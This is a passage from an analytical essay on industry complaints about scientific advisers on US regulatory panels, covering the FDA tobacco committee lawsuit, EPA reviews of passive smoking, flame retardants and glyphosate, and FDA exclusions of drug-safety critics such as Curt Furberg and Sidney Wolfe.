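The second was that the advisers had seen the companies' confidential information and might use it against them. The companies showed that the advisers had received such information but did not show that anyone had misused it or was about to. Williams noted that disclosing the information would be a crime.

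Third, the companies claimed that the advisers had shaped the report to help their work as witnesses. They cited hundreds of pending cases but could identify only two that involved a menthol smoker. In one case Henningfield had mentioned the report but said his evidence on menthol would have been the same without it, and the companies offered nothing to contradict him.

The court did not decide whether the conflicts were real, because it had no jurisdiction. In considering the first injury, Williams assumed for the sake of argument that the FDA had broken the rules by appointing the three without waivers. Leon's findings therefore have no legal force, but no higher court has said they were wrong.

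The opinion also records the companies' lawyer conceding to the judges that the companies might have had no claim if the FDA had granted waivers. A waiver would have required the FDA to admit the conflicts and explain why it needed these experts anyway. The FDA instead insisted that there were no conflicts to waive, and then spent nearly five years in court.

### The committee and menthol policy

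The challenged advisers had all left the committee by the time the FDA won its appeal. Benowitz and Henningfield left before Leon ruled. While the appeal was pending, the FDA had to follow Leon's order, so it rescreened every voting member under what it called "expanded" criteria. In March 2015 it announced that Samet and three others, Claudia Barone, Joanna Cohen and Suchitra Krishnan-Sarin, had left. They "either resigned or were removed", according to the Associated Press' *4 members of FDA tobacco panel leave after ruling on conflicts*. The companies had not challenged Barone, Cohen or Krishnan-Sarin in court, but the lawsuit led to their departure too.

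The R Street Institute's *Conflicts of interest exposed, FDA reorganizes tobacco advisory panel* went further and proposed barring anyone funded by the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, or by any of several health charities, arguing that these bodies are hostile to tobacco. By its own figures, this would have removed at least four of the remaining members. Such a rule would exclude most academics who study smoking and leave the FDA with advisers who know much less about it.

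The 2016 decision let the FDA use the menthol report again, but Venable's *FDA Dodges a Bullet* pointed out that the companies could still raise the advisers' conflicts if the report led to a rule. The FDA proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in April 2022. The Biden administration postponed a final decision in 2024, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025. The companies therefore had no final menthol rule to challenge on those grounds in the 14 years after the committee adopted its report.

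### The passive-smoking panel

In an earlier case, the industry tried to keep an expert off a panel solely because of his opinions. In June 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) released a draft report estimating that secondhand smoke caused as many as 3,800 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States. The EPA could not regulate tobacco smoke, but it planned to use the findings in a guide to workplace smoking restrictions. It asked its Science Advisory Board, a body of outside experts, to review the draft.

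David Burns, a lung specialist at the University of California, San Diego, had drafted the Surgeon General's 1986 report on passive smoking. EPA staff asked him to join the review in July 1990 and confirmed his place in a letter on 10 August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UCSD Doctor Reinstated on Smoke Study* (1990). That month the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, wrote to the head of the EPA, saying Burns was biased. Thomas Bliley, a Virginia congressman and industry ally, also asked the agency to drop him. Donald Barnes, the board's staff director, met tobacco representatives, and in October Burns learned he was off the panel.

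Barnes called Burns qualified but said he wanted reviewers without fervent public views about smoking. The board's executive committee reinstated Burns about a week later. An EPA spokesman said the industry's letter had "raised suspicions" of undue pressure, and that Barnes wanted a panel "beyond reproach". The Tobacco Institute had persuaded one official, but once Burns's removal became public, the agency had more to lose by keeping him off the panel than by reinstating him.

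Burns was not the only reviewer with a possible bias. The Los Angeles Times' *Impartial Panel for Smoking Study Proves Hard to Find* (1990) reported that six of the 16 had links to the Center for Indoor Air Research, which three tobacco companies had founded and almost entirely funded. Morton Lippmann, who chaired the EPA's indoor air committee, advised the centre for $800 a day. Another reviewer, James Woods, was asking Philip Morris for $1.2 million to study ventilation. Lippmann said that he did far more work for the EPA and had "more to lose by offending the EPA than industry", which suggests that an agency's regular advisers can also depend on the agency.

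Barnes told the newspaper that he usually looked for experts in the middle of the range of informed opinion, but that on smoking there might not be many. The government had once found such experts for the committee behind the Surgeon General's 1964 report. Burns described how it chose them in his testimony in a later lawsuit against the industry (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States' Written Direct Examination of Dr. David M. Burns*, 2014). The government picked experts with no public position on whether smoking caused disease, then let both the industry and health groups veto any name. Nobody used the veto, and the committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer.

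The 1964 method of choosing panel members gave the industry less reason to complain afterwards, but it depends on finding experts who have not taken a side. That becomes harder as a field matures. By 1990, many of the leading experts on passive smoking had published conclusions about it.

Miró and Cox reported in *EPA Science Board concludes passive smoke causes cancer* that the reviewers met in December 1990 and tentatively agreed that passive smoking causes cancer. Six of the 16 reviewers had links to the industry, so it is difficult to attribute that result to Burns's influence.

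### What the internal documents add

The companies' letters about Burns presented the dispute as one about fairness. Internal papers, which became public through lawsuits in the 1990s and later, show that the industry wanted more than balanced reviewers when it complained about the EPA. According to *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, the Tobacco Institute's executive committee approved a plan in April 1991 to prevent the EPA from releasing its assessment at all.

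Muggli, Hurt and Repace (2004), in *The tobacco industry's political efforts to derail the EPA report on ETS*, identified three industry strategies in the documents: lobbying the White House for new risk assessment standards that would delay the report, trying to have the subject transferred to the workplace safety agency, and accusing the EPA of improper procedure. They also found that Bliley and his staff worked closely with tobacco lawyers and executives. A reader of Bliley's letters in 1990 would have known that he represented a tobacco state, but not the extent of his work with the companies.

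Landman and Glantz (2009) report in *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Undermine Policy-Relevant Research* that Philip Morris called its tactics "sand in the gears". They blame these tactics for delaying the EPA's assessment of secondhand smoke by two and a half years, until December 1992. But that is the whole period between the draft and the final report, some of which the EPA would have needed anyway for review and revision.

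A later Philip Morris plan, "Action Plan: Scientists", proposed to raise doubts about researchers' "credibility and their integrity", partly by writing to their deans and placing advertisements through third parties. It named only one researcher, Stanton Glantz, who co-wrote the article describing the plan. His involvement is a reason to check his interpretation, but the article quotes the plan at length and the plan's wording is clear.

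These documents make it more likely that the complaint about Burns was tactical, because the same lobbying group and congressman were involved, but they don't prove it. The 1991 strategy and the later Philip Morris plan both came after his removal, and the three strategies concerned the EPA report as a whole. A proposal in a memo also doesn't prove that anyone carried it out, although Landman and Glantz matched several of the plan's proposals to later events.

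Internal papers can also contain sincere complaints. In a 1996 memo to R.J. Reynolds, an adviser named Horner accused the EPA of removing board members who had disagreed too loudly with it about dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and replacing them with "agreeable" scientists. He was writing privately to a client, so he had little reason to fake concern about fairness, though he may have been wrong about the EPA's motives.

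Most other industries have no such archive, as the European Environment Agency has noted. The record of the FDA lawsuit consists mainly of legal filings, which lawyers write to win. The filings show what the companies could prove about the advisers, but much less about whether the companies wanted an impartial committee or just a different report.

### Applying the five questions

The complaint about the FDA's advisers was factually accurate, and at least part of it was material. Henningfield's ownership stake was a real conflict of interest, and Benowitz's consulting at the time was close enough to the committee's work to need a waiver. The case against Samet was weak. The Tobacco Institute was right that Burns had strong public views, but it objected to his opinions and activism rather than to any financial interest in the outcome.

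The Burns complaint was inconsistent, since the *Los Angeles Times* reported no objection by the Tobacco Institute to the six reviewers with financial ties to an industry-funded centre. Lorillard and Reynolds had a better case. The law already barred the FDA committee's voting members from taking tobacco money, and the companies were asking for a similar rule on their competitors' money. But the tobacco industry's three representatives on the panel gave it access to the discussion that drug companies did not have.

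Neither demand suited the problem well. The EPA could address doubts about Burns by including reviewers with other views, which it had already done. In the FDA case, a waiver was the best remedy for the consultants, and Henningfield could have sold his stake or stayed out of the menthol work. Recusing all three would have left the committee without its chairman and two of its leading nicotine experts for its main task. Throwing out the whole report was excessive unless someone could show the conflicts had affected its conclusions.

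Both complaints went to officials who could act on them, and neither amounted to intimidation of the advisers. Bliley's involvement was more troubling than the lawsuit, because a congressman can pressure an agency without proving anything to a judge. The Philip Morris plan to write to scientists' deans differed from both complaints, because a dean has no power to correct a conflict of interest on a federal panel but can make a scientist's career harder.

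The companies had a financial interest in both disputes. Workplace smoking bans would reduce cigarette sales, and menthol was valuable enough that Reynolds offered $25 billion for Lorillard, its fellow plaintiff, in the month of Leon's ruling (Cormier and Clissold, 2014, *Court Finds Three Appointments Tainted the FDA's Tobacco Products Scientific Advisory Committee*). The FDA seems to have let the source of the complaint influence its answer. Sloan called its reply to Altria "incredibly dismissive". The committee had already finished its report by the time a judge examined the advisers' finances.

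## Drug safety critics removed from US advisory panels

The EPA briefly dropped David Burns from its passive-smoking panel over his public views, and the FDA has also excluded advisers for their views, which it calls an "intellectual conflict of interest". Between 2004 and 2011, the FDA told three critics of prescription drugs that they could not sit or vote on a panel because of their opinions. It has admitted that in one case the manufacturer complained before it acted.

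### Curt Furberg and Bextra

In September 2004 the drug company Merck stopped selling Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller, after a long trial found that it doubled patients' risk of a heart attack. Vioxx was a COX-2 inhibitor, one of a class of drugs designed to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers such as ibuprofen. Pfizer sold the other two COX-2 inhibitors on the US market, Celebrex and Bextra. The FDA called a meeting of outside advisers for February 2005 to ask whether Pfizer's drugs carried the same danger.

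Curt Furberg, a professor of public health sciences at Wake Forest University, sat on the FDA's drug safety committee. In November 2004 he and Garret FitzGerald, a cardiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, released an analysis of 12 Bextra trials with 5,930 patients. Patients who took Bextra had more than twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those who took a placebo, according to *Doctors Don't Agree on Bextra Risk* (Ozols, 2004). Furberg told *The New York Times* that "Bextra is no different than Vioxx" and that Pfizer was trying to suppress the information.

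On 11 November, a federal holiday, an FDA official phoned Furberg and withdrew his invitation to the February meeting. The reason, according to NBC News' *FDA bars critic from meeting*, was an "intellectual conflict of interest". Furberg kept his place on the committee and could still address the panel as a member of the public.

Sandra Kweder, the acting head of the FDA's office of new drugs, defended Furberg's removal in a *Wall Street Journal* story that BioSpace reprinted as *FDA Removes Panel Member From Drug Review*. She said the agency routinely screened advisers for intellectual as well as financial interests, and that someone who had already written a paper on a subject could hardly be objective about it at the meeting. Furberg said, "I drew a conclusion, and I'm off."

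Kweder's test was too broad. Many of the people who understood these drugs had written papers about them, including doctors who had run the manufacturers' trials, and by her reasoning none of them could be objective. A narrower test makes more sense, since the panel was likely to discuss Furberg's own analysis and he had accused Pfizer of hiding evidence. The FDA could have asked him to present his study, step back while the others assessed it, and take part in the rest of the meeting.

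### Pfizer's objections

Pfizer called Furberg's conclusions "unsubstantiated". It objected mainly that he and FitzGerald had combined patients recovering from heart surgery with ordinary arthritis patients, whose risk was much lower. Gail Cawkwell, a medical director at Pfizer, told Ozols that the resulting picture was "more frightening than it should be". William White, a professor of medicine at the University of Connecticut, called the analysis "way off base". In a study he had led of nearly 8,000 arthritis patients, those who took Bextra for six to 52 weeks had about as many heart problems as those who took a placebo or another painkiller. Pink Sheet's *Bextra Meta-Analyses Could Be Taken Up At February COX-2 Advisory Cmte* reported that Pfizer was also relying on an analysis of 8,000 patients, apparently the same one.

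Furberg replied that he had examined the two groups separately before pooling them. That partly answers the objection, but if most of the heart attacks came from the surgery trials, the pooled figure was little guide to an arthritis patient's risk.

The two sides also disagreed about the burden of proof. Furberg said Pfizer considered its drug safe until more information came in, while he wanted to know it was safe before millions of people took it.

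FDA staff later partly agreed with both Pfizer and Furberg. In *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, Jenkins and Seligman (2005) noted that there had been no long-term trial comparing Bextra with a placebo or an older painkiller. Two short trials in patients just after heart bypass surgery had found about double the risk, and a third, after other kinds of surgery, had found no difference. They agreed with Pfizer that the bypass results were difficult to apply to long-term users. But they recommended assuming that Bextra was as risky as the other COX-2 inhibitors until trials showed otherwise, which was close to Furberg's position.

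No available record shows that Pfizer asked the FDA to remove Furberg. A Pfizer spokeswoman said the company had nothing to do with it and "would never intervene in any way" in the agency's process. Furberg could not contradict her, telling Fox News, "I didn't ask who was behind it." Pfizer had an obvious motive, but Kweder's explanation is enough to account for the decision, because officials could have read Furberg's comments in the newspaper themselves.

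### Furberg's return

Lester Crawford, the acting commissioner, soon backed away from the exclusion, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA May Allow Furberg To Participate In COX-2 Advisory Committee*, and the agency then formally invited Furberg back. It had originally planned to seat only two members of the drug safety committee alongside its arthritis committee, but now it invited the whole drug safety committee, as Pink Sheet's *FDA COX-2 Review Will Include Input From Furberg* reported. This second change probably mattered more than Furberg's own seat, since it added a group of specialists in the harm drugs do.

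Furberg continued to comment publicly. On the eve of the meeting, *The New England Journal of Medicine* released an editorial in which he advised doctors who needed to prescribe a COX-2 inhibitor to use the lowest effective dose for a short time. The FDA let him vote even though he had by then taken a public position on the whole class of drugs.

### The February 2005 votes

The joint panel met for three days, and all 32 voting members agreed that the three drugs raised the risk of heart problems. They then voted on whether each drug's benefits justified selling it.

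A week later *The New York Times* reported that ten of the 32 had recent financial ties to Merck, Pfizer or Novartis, which was seeking approval for a similar drug. The ties ranged from research projects to speaking fees. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that often criticised the FDA, had checked the members' names against medical journals and other public records. California Healthline's *10 Members of FDA Advisory Committee on COX-2 Inhibitors Had Past Ties* gives enough detail to work out all the votes:

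| Votes for and against sale | Whole panel | Ten members with ties | Other 22 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrex | 31–1 | 10–0 | 21–1 |
| Bextra | 17–13, two abstained | 9–1 | 8–12, two abstained |
| Vioxx | 17–15 | 9–1 | 8–14 |

Without the ten, the panel would have voted 12 to 8 to withdraw Bextra and 14 to 8 against letting Vioxx return. Furberg's vote could not have changed any of the three results, because each drug would have had a majority without him.

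The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the ten had been chosen at random from the 32, the probability that nine or more of them backed Vioxx would have been less than 1%. But the ten may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

The most obvious alternative explanation is medical speciality. The Hospitalist's *FDA Now Reviewing Panel's Nod to COX-2s* reported that rheumatologists tipped the close votes in favour of the drugs. Rheumatologists treat people with chronic joint pain and see the benefits of a painkiller more often than they see the heart attacks. They are also the doctors a company is most likely to hire to test or promote an arthritis drug. If rheumatologists favoured these drugs whether or not a company had paid them, the published tally could look the same. Comparing paid and unpaid rheumatologists would help separate the two explanations, but the tally does not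 list members by speciality, and the groups would be tiny.

Companies may also choose consultants who already think well of their products. In that case the opinion comes before the payment, although the payment might still make the opinion harder to change later.

The tally also groups together advisers whose financial ties should have given them different interests. A consultant for Merck had no financial reason to protect Pfizer's Bextra, and might have gained if that competing drug left the market. Yet nine of the ten backed Bextra, and nine backed Vioxx. General sympathy for drug companies, or a rheumatologist's belief that patients need a choice of painkillers, could explain these votes better than loyalty to one client.

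The consumer group found 17 more members with other links to drug companies, according to NZ Herald's *Vioxx 'conflicts' queried*, including three whose ties to Merck or Pfizer the group considered too old to count. Only five of the 32 members had no known industry link. If the older and looser ties also made members friendlier to the drugs, the gap between the ten and the rest understates their effect.

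Subtracting ten votes does not show how the panel would have voted without those ten people. The FDA would have given their seats to others, and the three-day discussion would have been different. Studies of many meetings can better estimate the effect of financial ties.

Eight of the ten told the *Times* that their ties had not influenced them, and the other two declined to comment. Some said the research money had gone to their universities. John Farrar, a neurologist who had received research funds from Pfizer, said the FDA would struggle to find good people "who never spoke to a pharmaceutical company". A lawyer for patients suing over Vioxx said advisers were afraid of losing lucrative research work if they voted no, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. He had a stake in that claim, and neither he nor the advisers could prove what had influenced the votes.

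The FDA's treatment of the ten is easier to criticise than their votes. CBS News' *Was Painkiller Panel Stacked?* reported that before the meeting an official read out a statement setting potential conflicts aside because the agenda involved "issues of broad applicability" and no product was up for approval. Three months earlier the FDA had barred Furberg from the same meeting over his opinion of one drug, Bextra. An agenda general enough to excuse a consulting fee from Pfizer should also have excused his paper about Bextra. Alastair Wood, who chaired the panel and voted against both Bextra and Vioxx, said the FDA should have disclosed the ties. Senator Charles Grassley asked the agency for details and said the report had "marred" the panel's recommendation, according to California Healthline's *Grassley Requests Information on FDA's COX-2 Inhibitor Panel's Financial Ties to Industry*.

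### Bextra's withdrawal

On 7 April 2005 the FDA asked Pfizer to take Bextra off the market, and Pfizer did so (Harder, *Company pulls pain drug from market*). The withdrawal went against the panel's narrow majority, but it does not show that the ten voted dishonestly or that Furberg's figures were right.

Jenkins and Seligman recommended withdrawing Bextra largely because, apart from its heart risk, it caused rare, sometimes fatal skin reactions, apparently more often than similar drugs did. The agency had received seven reports of deaths, and nobody had shown that Bextra had any advantage that offset this risk. Celebrex, which Jenkins and Seligman assumed had a similar heart risk, stayed on sale with a stronger warning. Merck never brought Vioxx back.

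The FDA also ordered heart warnings for older prescription painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen. Pfizer had asked for these warnings in a letter dated 10 March 2005, which the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, later obtained. Furberg complained that warning about everything diluted the message about COX-2 inhibitors.

The center presented the decision as a gift to Pfizer that departed from the panel's advice, but the panel had voted 28 to 0 to tell users of the older drugs that long-term safety data were missing, and FDA staff gave detailed scientific reasons for treating the drugs alike. The letter shows that Pfizer lobbied the agency on the substance of the decision. Regulated companies ordinarily do this, and it is very different from asking the agency to remove an adviser.

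### Sanjay Kaul and prasugrel

Four years later, a company did complain about an adviser. Eli Lilly wanted approval for prasugrel, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. Sanjay Kaul, of Cedars-Sinai Medical Center, was a regular voting member of the FDA's heart drug committee and knew the prasugrel data well. Shortly before the committee met on 3 February 2009, the FDA told him not to take part. The committee then voted 9 to 0 for approval, according to CBS News' *FDA's Prasugrel Machinations Seem Bound to Attract Doubt*.

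Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, later said that Lilly had contacted the agency days before the meeting and suggested that Kaul had "an intellectual bias" against the drug. Lower-level officials thought it was too late to assess the claim properly, so they excluded him. Woodcock said the officials should have consulted their superiors, and that the FDA had since concluded that Kaul did not have an unreasonable bias. In remarks carried by Pharmaceutical Processing World, she said, "At every step of the way errors were made by multiple parties."

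Lilly was entitled to raise its concern with the FDA, which could judge it. The FDA was more at fault, because it excluded anyone whose case it had no time to examine, and this gave companies a reason to complain as late as possible. Setting a deadline for objections, and letting advisers keep their seats if a late complaint is still unresolved, would remove that incentive.

Kaul's vote could not have changed the 9–0 result, but he might have changed the discussion. Public Citizen's *Letter to FDA About Safety of Prasugrel (Effient)* objected to his removal and noted that the panel had included nobody from the drug safety committee. Public Citizen wanted a prominent warning about bleeding. Like the Furberg episode, the panel's makeup suggests that leaving out a whole speciality can matter as much as leaving out one critic.

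The FDA changed how it screened for intellectual conflicts, and members of Congress demanded an explanation, according to Pink Sheet's *Prasugrel Intellectual Bias*. Kaul continued to serve as an adviser and later took part in nearly all the committee's meetings on new anti-clotting drugs, according to a note in Pink Sheet's *Prasugrel Advisory Committee Highlights FDA's Continued Credibility Gap*.

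### Sidney Wolfe and Yaz

Sidney Wolfe directed Public Citizen's health research group and was, like Furberg, a member of the FDA's drug safety committee. In December 2011 that committee and another were due to discuss whether Bayer's contraceptive pills Yaz and Yasmin caused too many blood clots. Less than 48 hours before the meeting, an FDA official phoned Wolfe to say that he could not take part as a member. Wolfe said in a statement, *Removal of Consumer Advocate From December 8 Advisory Committee Meeting*, that the agency had cited an article in his group's newsletter as an "intellectual conflict of interest".

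The FDA offered him a non-voting seat, which he at first refused and later accepted. The panel voted 15 to 11 that the benefits of the pills outweighed their risks.

The FDA had better grounds here than with Furberg, because Wolfe's group had already told its readers that the pills were unacceptable for use, which was very close to the question before the panel. The American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), another advocacy group, supported his exclusion. Its *Say goodbye to a Wolfe in sheep's clothing* noted that agencies often exclude experts over industry money, and attributed the decision to Woodcock herself, so junior staff could not be blamed this time. Letting Wolfe speak but not vote was also milder than removing him entirely, and it preserved most of what he could contribute, because he could still question Bayer's evidence publicly.

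In January 2012 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that three other panel members, all of whom had voted, had ties to industry that the public had not been told about. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, counted four members with such ties, including the acting chair, in *FDA Advisors on Yaz and Yasmin Have Industry Ties* (2012). The FDA (2012) replied that it publishes the waivers it grants, but that the law forbids it to release members' financial reports when it finds no conflict. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the FDA had judged those ties as strictly as it had judged a newsletter.

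Wolfe's vote alone would not have changed the outcome. Adding him and removing the three members in the *Journal*'s report would have produced a 12–12 tie if all three had supported the pills. Bayer said it had no input into the panel's make-up, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. No available record shows that Bayer complained about Wolfe.

These three exclusions suggest that a company may not be behind every removal. Lilly intervened in one of them, as the FDA acknowledged. In the cases of Furberg and Wolfe, FDA officials seem to have treated an opinion as a conflict of interest without any prompting. Such exclusions benefit the maker of a disputed drug whether or not it sought them.

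### John Buse and Avandia

Companies have also targeted critics without asking a regulator to act. The best-documented case is that of John Buse, a diabetes specialist at the University of North Carolina. In 1999 he said at two medical conferences that Avandia, a new diabetes drug, might raise the risk of heart disease. Its maker, SmithKline Beecham, merged into GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) the following year.

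Congressional investigators later obtained the company's emails and set them out in the Senate Finance Committee's *The Intimidation of Dr. John Buse and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2007). Executives discussed Buse under the heading "Avandia Renegade". One email proposed a firm letter warning him not to repeat his claims. If he did, the company would "complain up his academic line" and contact the organisations that accredited his teaching. In an email copied to the chief executive, Tachi Yamada, the head of research, wrote that the company could either sue Buse "for knowingly defaming our product" or launch a "well planned offensive" to promote the drug.

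Yamada then phoned Buse's department chairman. Buse heard "implied threats of lawsuits" and learned that the company thought he was "for sale" because he had taken speaking fees from Takeda, which sold a competing drug. Within days he wrote to Yamada, "Please call off the dogs." He also signed a company-drafted letter qualifying his remarks. Company staff called it his "retraction letter" and discussed showing it to financial analysts. After one conversation about Buse's position, a financial firm agreed to remove a question mark it had placed beside Avandia's effects on the heart.

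The complaint about Takeda's money was true, and Buse had disclosed his consulting for Takeda and its partner Lilly to the FDA. A company worried about bias could have raised it with the conference organisers or published its own interpretation of the data. Threatening a lawsuit through the chairman had nothing to do with checking a conflict of interest, and it fits the definition of intimidation whether or not Buse was right about Avandia.

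The pressure stopped Buse from criticising the drug in public, but in March 2000 he wrote to the FDA commissioner that he remained concerned and that Avandia might have "adverse cardiac outcomes". The company obtained the letter and drafted a reply accusing him of making "unsubstantiated allegations". It later tried to win him over, and by 2002 its staff were discussing him as a possible investigator for a new version of the drug. Buse also had some interest in better relations, since he had asked the company in 2000 to help pay for a medical education programme.

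In 2005 he told a colleague, the cardiologist Steven Nissen, "I was certainly intimidated by them". He added that he had not had data as detailed as Nissen's and had decided the fight was not worth it. His lack of detailed data complicates the committee staff's suggestion that some heart attacks might have been avoided if the company had listened in 1999. The FDA's estimate of 83,000 extra heart attacks drew on far more evidence eight years later, and the agency lifted most of its restrictions on Avandia in 2013 after a re-examined trial did not show a higher risk.

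GSK first called the allegation of intimidation "absolutely false". It later conceded that "perhaps we could have handled interactions with Dr. Buse better", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *GlaxoSmithKline Tried to Silence the Scientist*. That article claims the retraction letter kept Avandia on the market for another decade. This is hard to believe because the letter went to people who advised investors, while the FDA had Buse's warning in writing.

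The Senate staff likened this to the treatment of Gurkirpal Singh, a Stanford researcher who had asked Merck for data on Vioxx. Singh testified in 2004 that a Merck executive had called his superiors, and that the company had warned it would make life very difficult for him if he persisted. In both cases the company contacted the critic's employer. A department head can be a more effective source of pressure on an academic than a regulator, because the department controls the academic's job rather than just a seat on a panel.

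### David Graham and the FDA

David Graham came under pressure from his own managers. He was associate director for science in the FDA's drug safety office and had spent his entire 20-year career at the agency, as he told senators in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (2004). He had studied the records of 1.4 million patients and found that those taking high doses of Vioxx had more than three times the risk of heart attacks and sudden cardiac death of those taking Celebrex.

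Graham told Grassley that officials had "ostracized" him and made "veiled threats" when he sought clearance to publish, according to the Center for Effective Government's *FDA Squelches Findings of Own Scientist.... Again* (2004). A week before Merck withdrew Vioxx, senior staff had asked why he was studying the drug's harms at all. *The Lancet* was about to print his paper when one of his directors contacted the editor and accused Graham of scientific misconduct. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, a medical journal article, calls the accusation unfounded and says Graham needed protection from Congress to keep his job.

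Much of this is Graham's side of a bitter dispute. The approach to *The Lancet* is the most telling part, because allegations of misconduct usually go first to the institution, which can investigate them. Taking the allegation to the journal just before publication was a way to stop the paper before anyone had tested the claim. These accounts contain accusations against FDA managers, but none that Merck took part. The managers had their own reasons to be defensive, since the agency had approved Vioxx and kept it on the market.

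In January 2005 the FDA told Graham he could publish, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Allows Research on Painkiller Vioxx by Graham To Be Published*. His paper estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Graham needed the agency's permission to publish and depended on it for his salary, whereas Furberg presented his Bextra analysis at a conference without asking the FDA and still had his professorship after the agency took away his seat.

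## Chemical and vaccine panels changed on conflict-of-interest grounds

Like drug companies, trade groups for chemical makers have complained to regulators about advisers, objecting to a scientist on an EPA panel in 2007 and to another in 2016. Both times, the agency left the scientist out of its final panel report or roster. In 2017 and 2025, US officials went further, citing conflicts of interest to change who could sit on whole panels.

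### Deborah Rice and flame retardants

In February 2007 five outside scientists reviewed the EPA's draft assessments of four PBDEs, flame retardants used in televisions and other goods. A contractor had picked the reviewers and asked Deborah Rice, a toxicologist at Maine's public health agency, to chair the panel. The EPA posted each reviewer's comments on its website in March.

A week before the panel met, Rice told Maine legislators that the state should ban deca, one of the four chemicals. In May the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade group, wrote to George Gray, the head of the EPA's research office. It attached a newspaper report of her testimony and said it "could suggest the potential for bias", according to PBS's *Ouster of scientist from EPA panel shows industry clout*. The council asked the EPA to base its assessment on other people's opinions.

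On 14 August the EPA deleted Rice's comments from the panel's report without explanation. In November, after the council wrote again, the EPA added a note attributing the deletion to "the perception of a potential conflict of interest."

The fullest account is a report from the EPA's inspector general, *No Violations Found Regarding Removal of Comments from an External Peer Review* (Bialek, 2009), which concluded that the agency had broken no rule, largely because it had no applicable rule. The agency's handbook covered the choice of reviewers but not complaints that arrived after they had finished. The panel was also not a formal advisory committee, so the law on those committees did not apply.

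Gray and a colleague told Bialek that the problem was Rice's failure to disclose her testimony. This was the best argument against her, because the day after she testified, the contractor emailed the reviewers to ask whether anything had changed that would give them a conflict, and she replied, "No Changes." But the email asked about "particularly financial changes", so she may have been thinking only of money. Some of Gray's staff remembered a different reason, that her testimony made her look biased, and the EPA's letters to the council mentioned only a potential conflict of interest.

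The EPA's handbook is stricter about opinions than the federal ethics rules. It advises staff to avoid experts who have clearly "taken sides", but it also suggests that reviewers can address the problem by disclosing their past involvement at the start of a meeting. In NRDC's *Coalition letter to EPA re PBDE peer review*, environmental groups quoted another part of EPA policy, which allows an agency to balance reviewers' perspectives against each other. A note beside Rice's comments about her testimony would have told readers what they needed to know.

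Rice (2008) told Congress that this type of assessment does not consider whether to ban a chemical. The distinction is fair, but she had also told the legislators that deca quickly breaks down into compounds known to be dangerous, which is a scientific claim about its safety. The EPA's response was still too broad. Chemistry World's *Letters reveal ACC pushed for 'biased' chairwoman of scientific panel to go* reported that the agency deleted her comments on all four chemicals, although her public statements concerned only deca.

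EPA staff found no sign that Rice had influenced the other reviewers, who had made many of the same points. Deleting her comments therefore did not change the panel's conclusions, but it showed trade groups that they could read a reviewer's comments and then get them removed from the record.

The Environmental Working Group, which campaigns against toxic chemicals, alleged a double standard. Its *Caving to Industry Pressure, EPA Fires Chair of Chemical Panel* said the EPA had left "dozens of scientists with direct ties to the chemical industry" on review panels. Rice's panel had only five members, so most of those scientists must have sat on other panels. The comparison shows that the EPA tolerated industry ties in general, but not that it ignored one on Rice's panel.

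### Peter Infante and glyphosate

Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's Roundup, is the world's most widely used weedkiller. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. EPA staff disagreed, and EPA arranged for a scientific panel to review their evaluation on 18–21 October 2016. *FIFRA SAP Panel Roster for Glyphosate Review* (2016), which EPA published two weeks before the meeting, included Peter Infante, a consultant who had spent 24 years at the US workplace safety agency. He was the only epidemiologist (a specialist in patterns of disease in human populations) on the panel.

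On 12 October CropLife America, the pesticide makers' trade group, asked the EPA to exclude Infante from the panel. *FIFRA Scientific Advisory Panel; Notice of Public Meeting* (2016) sets out the group's case. Infante had testified against Monsanto and related companies, always for the plaintiffs. He had called industry-funded research "prostituted science", and the panel would have to read a lot of it. Two federal judges had also thrown out his testimony in cases against oil companies. One of them found that he had "cherry-picked data", and he had told her he did one of his calculations on a sticky note.

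The judges' rulings are the most serious part of the letter. The panel needed an epidemiologist to weigh conflicting studies fairly, and the judges thought Infante had failed to do that. But this complaint is about his competence and has little to do with a conflict of interest. The financial argument was weak, since the latest of the four Monsanto cases that CropLife listed dated from 2005. Tobacco companies had a much stronger financial argument against Neal Benowitz, who had hundreds of pending cases.

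If a published opinion on glyphosate were the test, another panel member, Kenneth Portier of the American Cancer Society, would have been a more obvious person to exclude than Infante. CropLife quoted nothing that Infante had said about glyphosate, but it did quote Portier, who had said that the weedkiller belonged on California's list of chemicals that may cause cancer. Portier's brother was also a prominent critic of glyphosate. CropLife asked only for an assurance that Portier had an open mind, and he kept his seat.

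Two days after the letter, the EPA postponed the meeting (*Scientific Advisory Panel Meeting on Glyphosate Postponed*, 2016). The agency then told reporters that a panel member had left voluntarily. It would not name the member and said CropLife's letter was "a separate issue", according to Agri-Pulse's *EPA postpones glyphosate review because of voluntary departure* (2016). When the agency published a new list in November, Infante was the only person missing from it.

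The timing makes the EPA's explanation hard to accept in full. Infante was still willing to take part in December, when he spoke at the rescheduled meeting as a member of the public, according to the campaign site GMWatch (2016). He may have withdrawn in October for personal reasons, or because officials made it clear they wanted him to. A resignation letter or an email from the EPA could show which.

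The new panel had four extra members, who the EPA said strengthened its epidemiology (Agri-Pulse's *EPA reconfigures reschedules glyphosate panel* (2016)). Their addition addressed CropLife's reasonable concern that one person would dominate the subject, and would have addressed it even if Infante had stayed. The panel also included two private consultants, Kenny Crump and Laura Green. The EPA's biographical sketch of Green lists her consulting fields but not her clients, so a reader could not tell whether she had worked for pesticide makers. In December the panel split between members who agreed with EPA staff that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer and others who thought the evidence was "suggestive" of a risk.

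### The EPA's ban on its own grant holders

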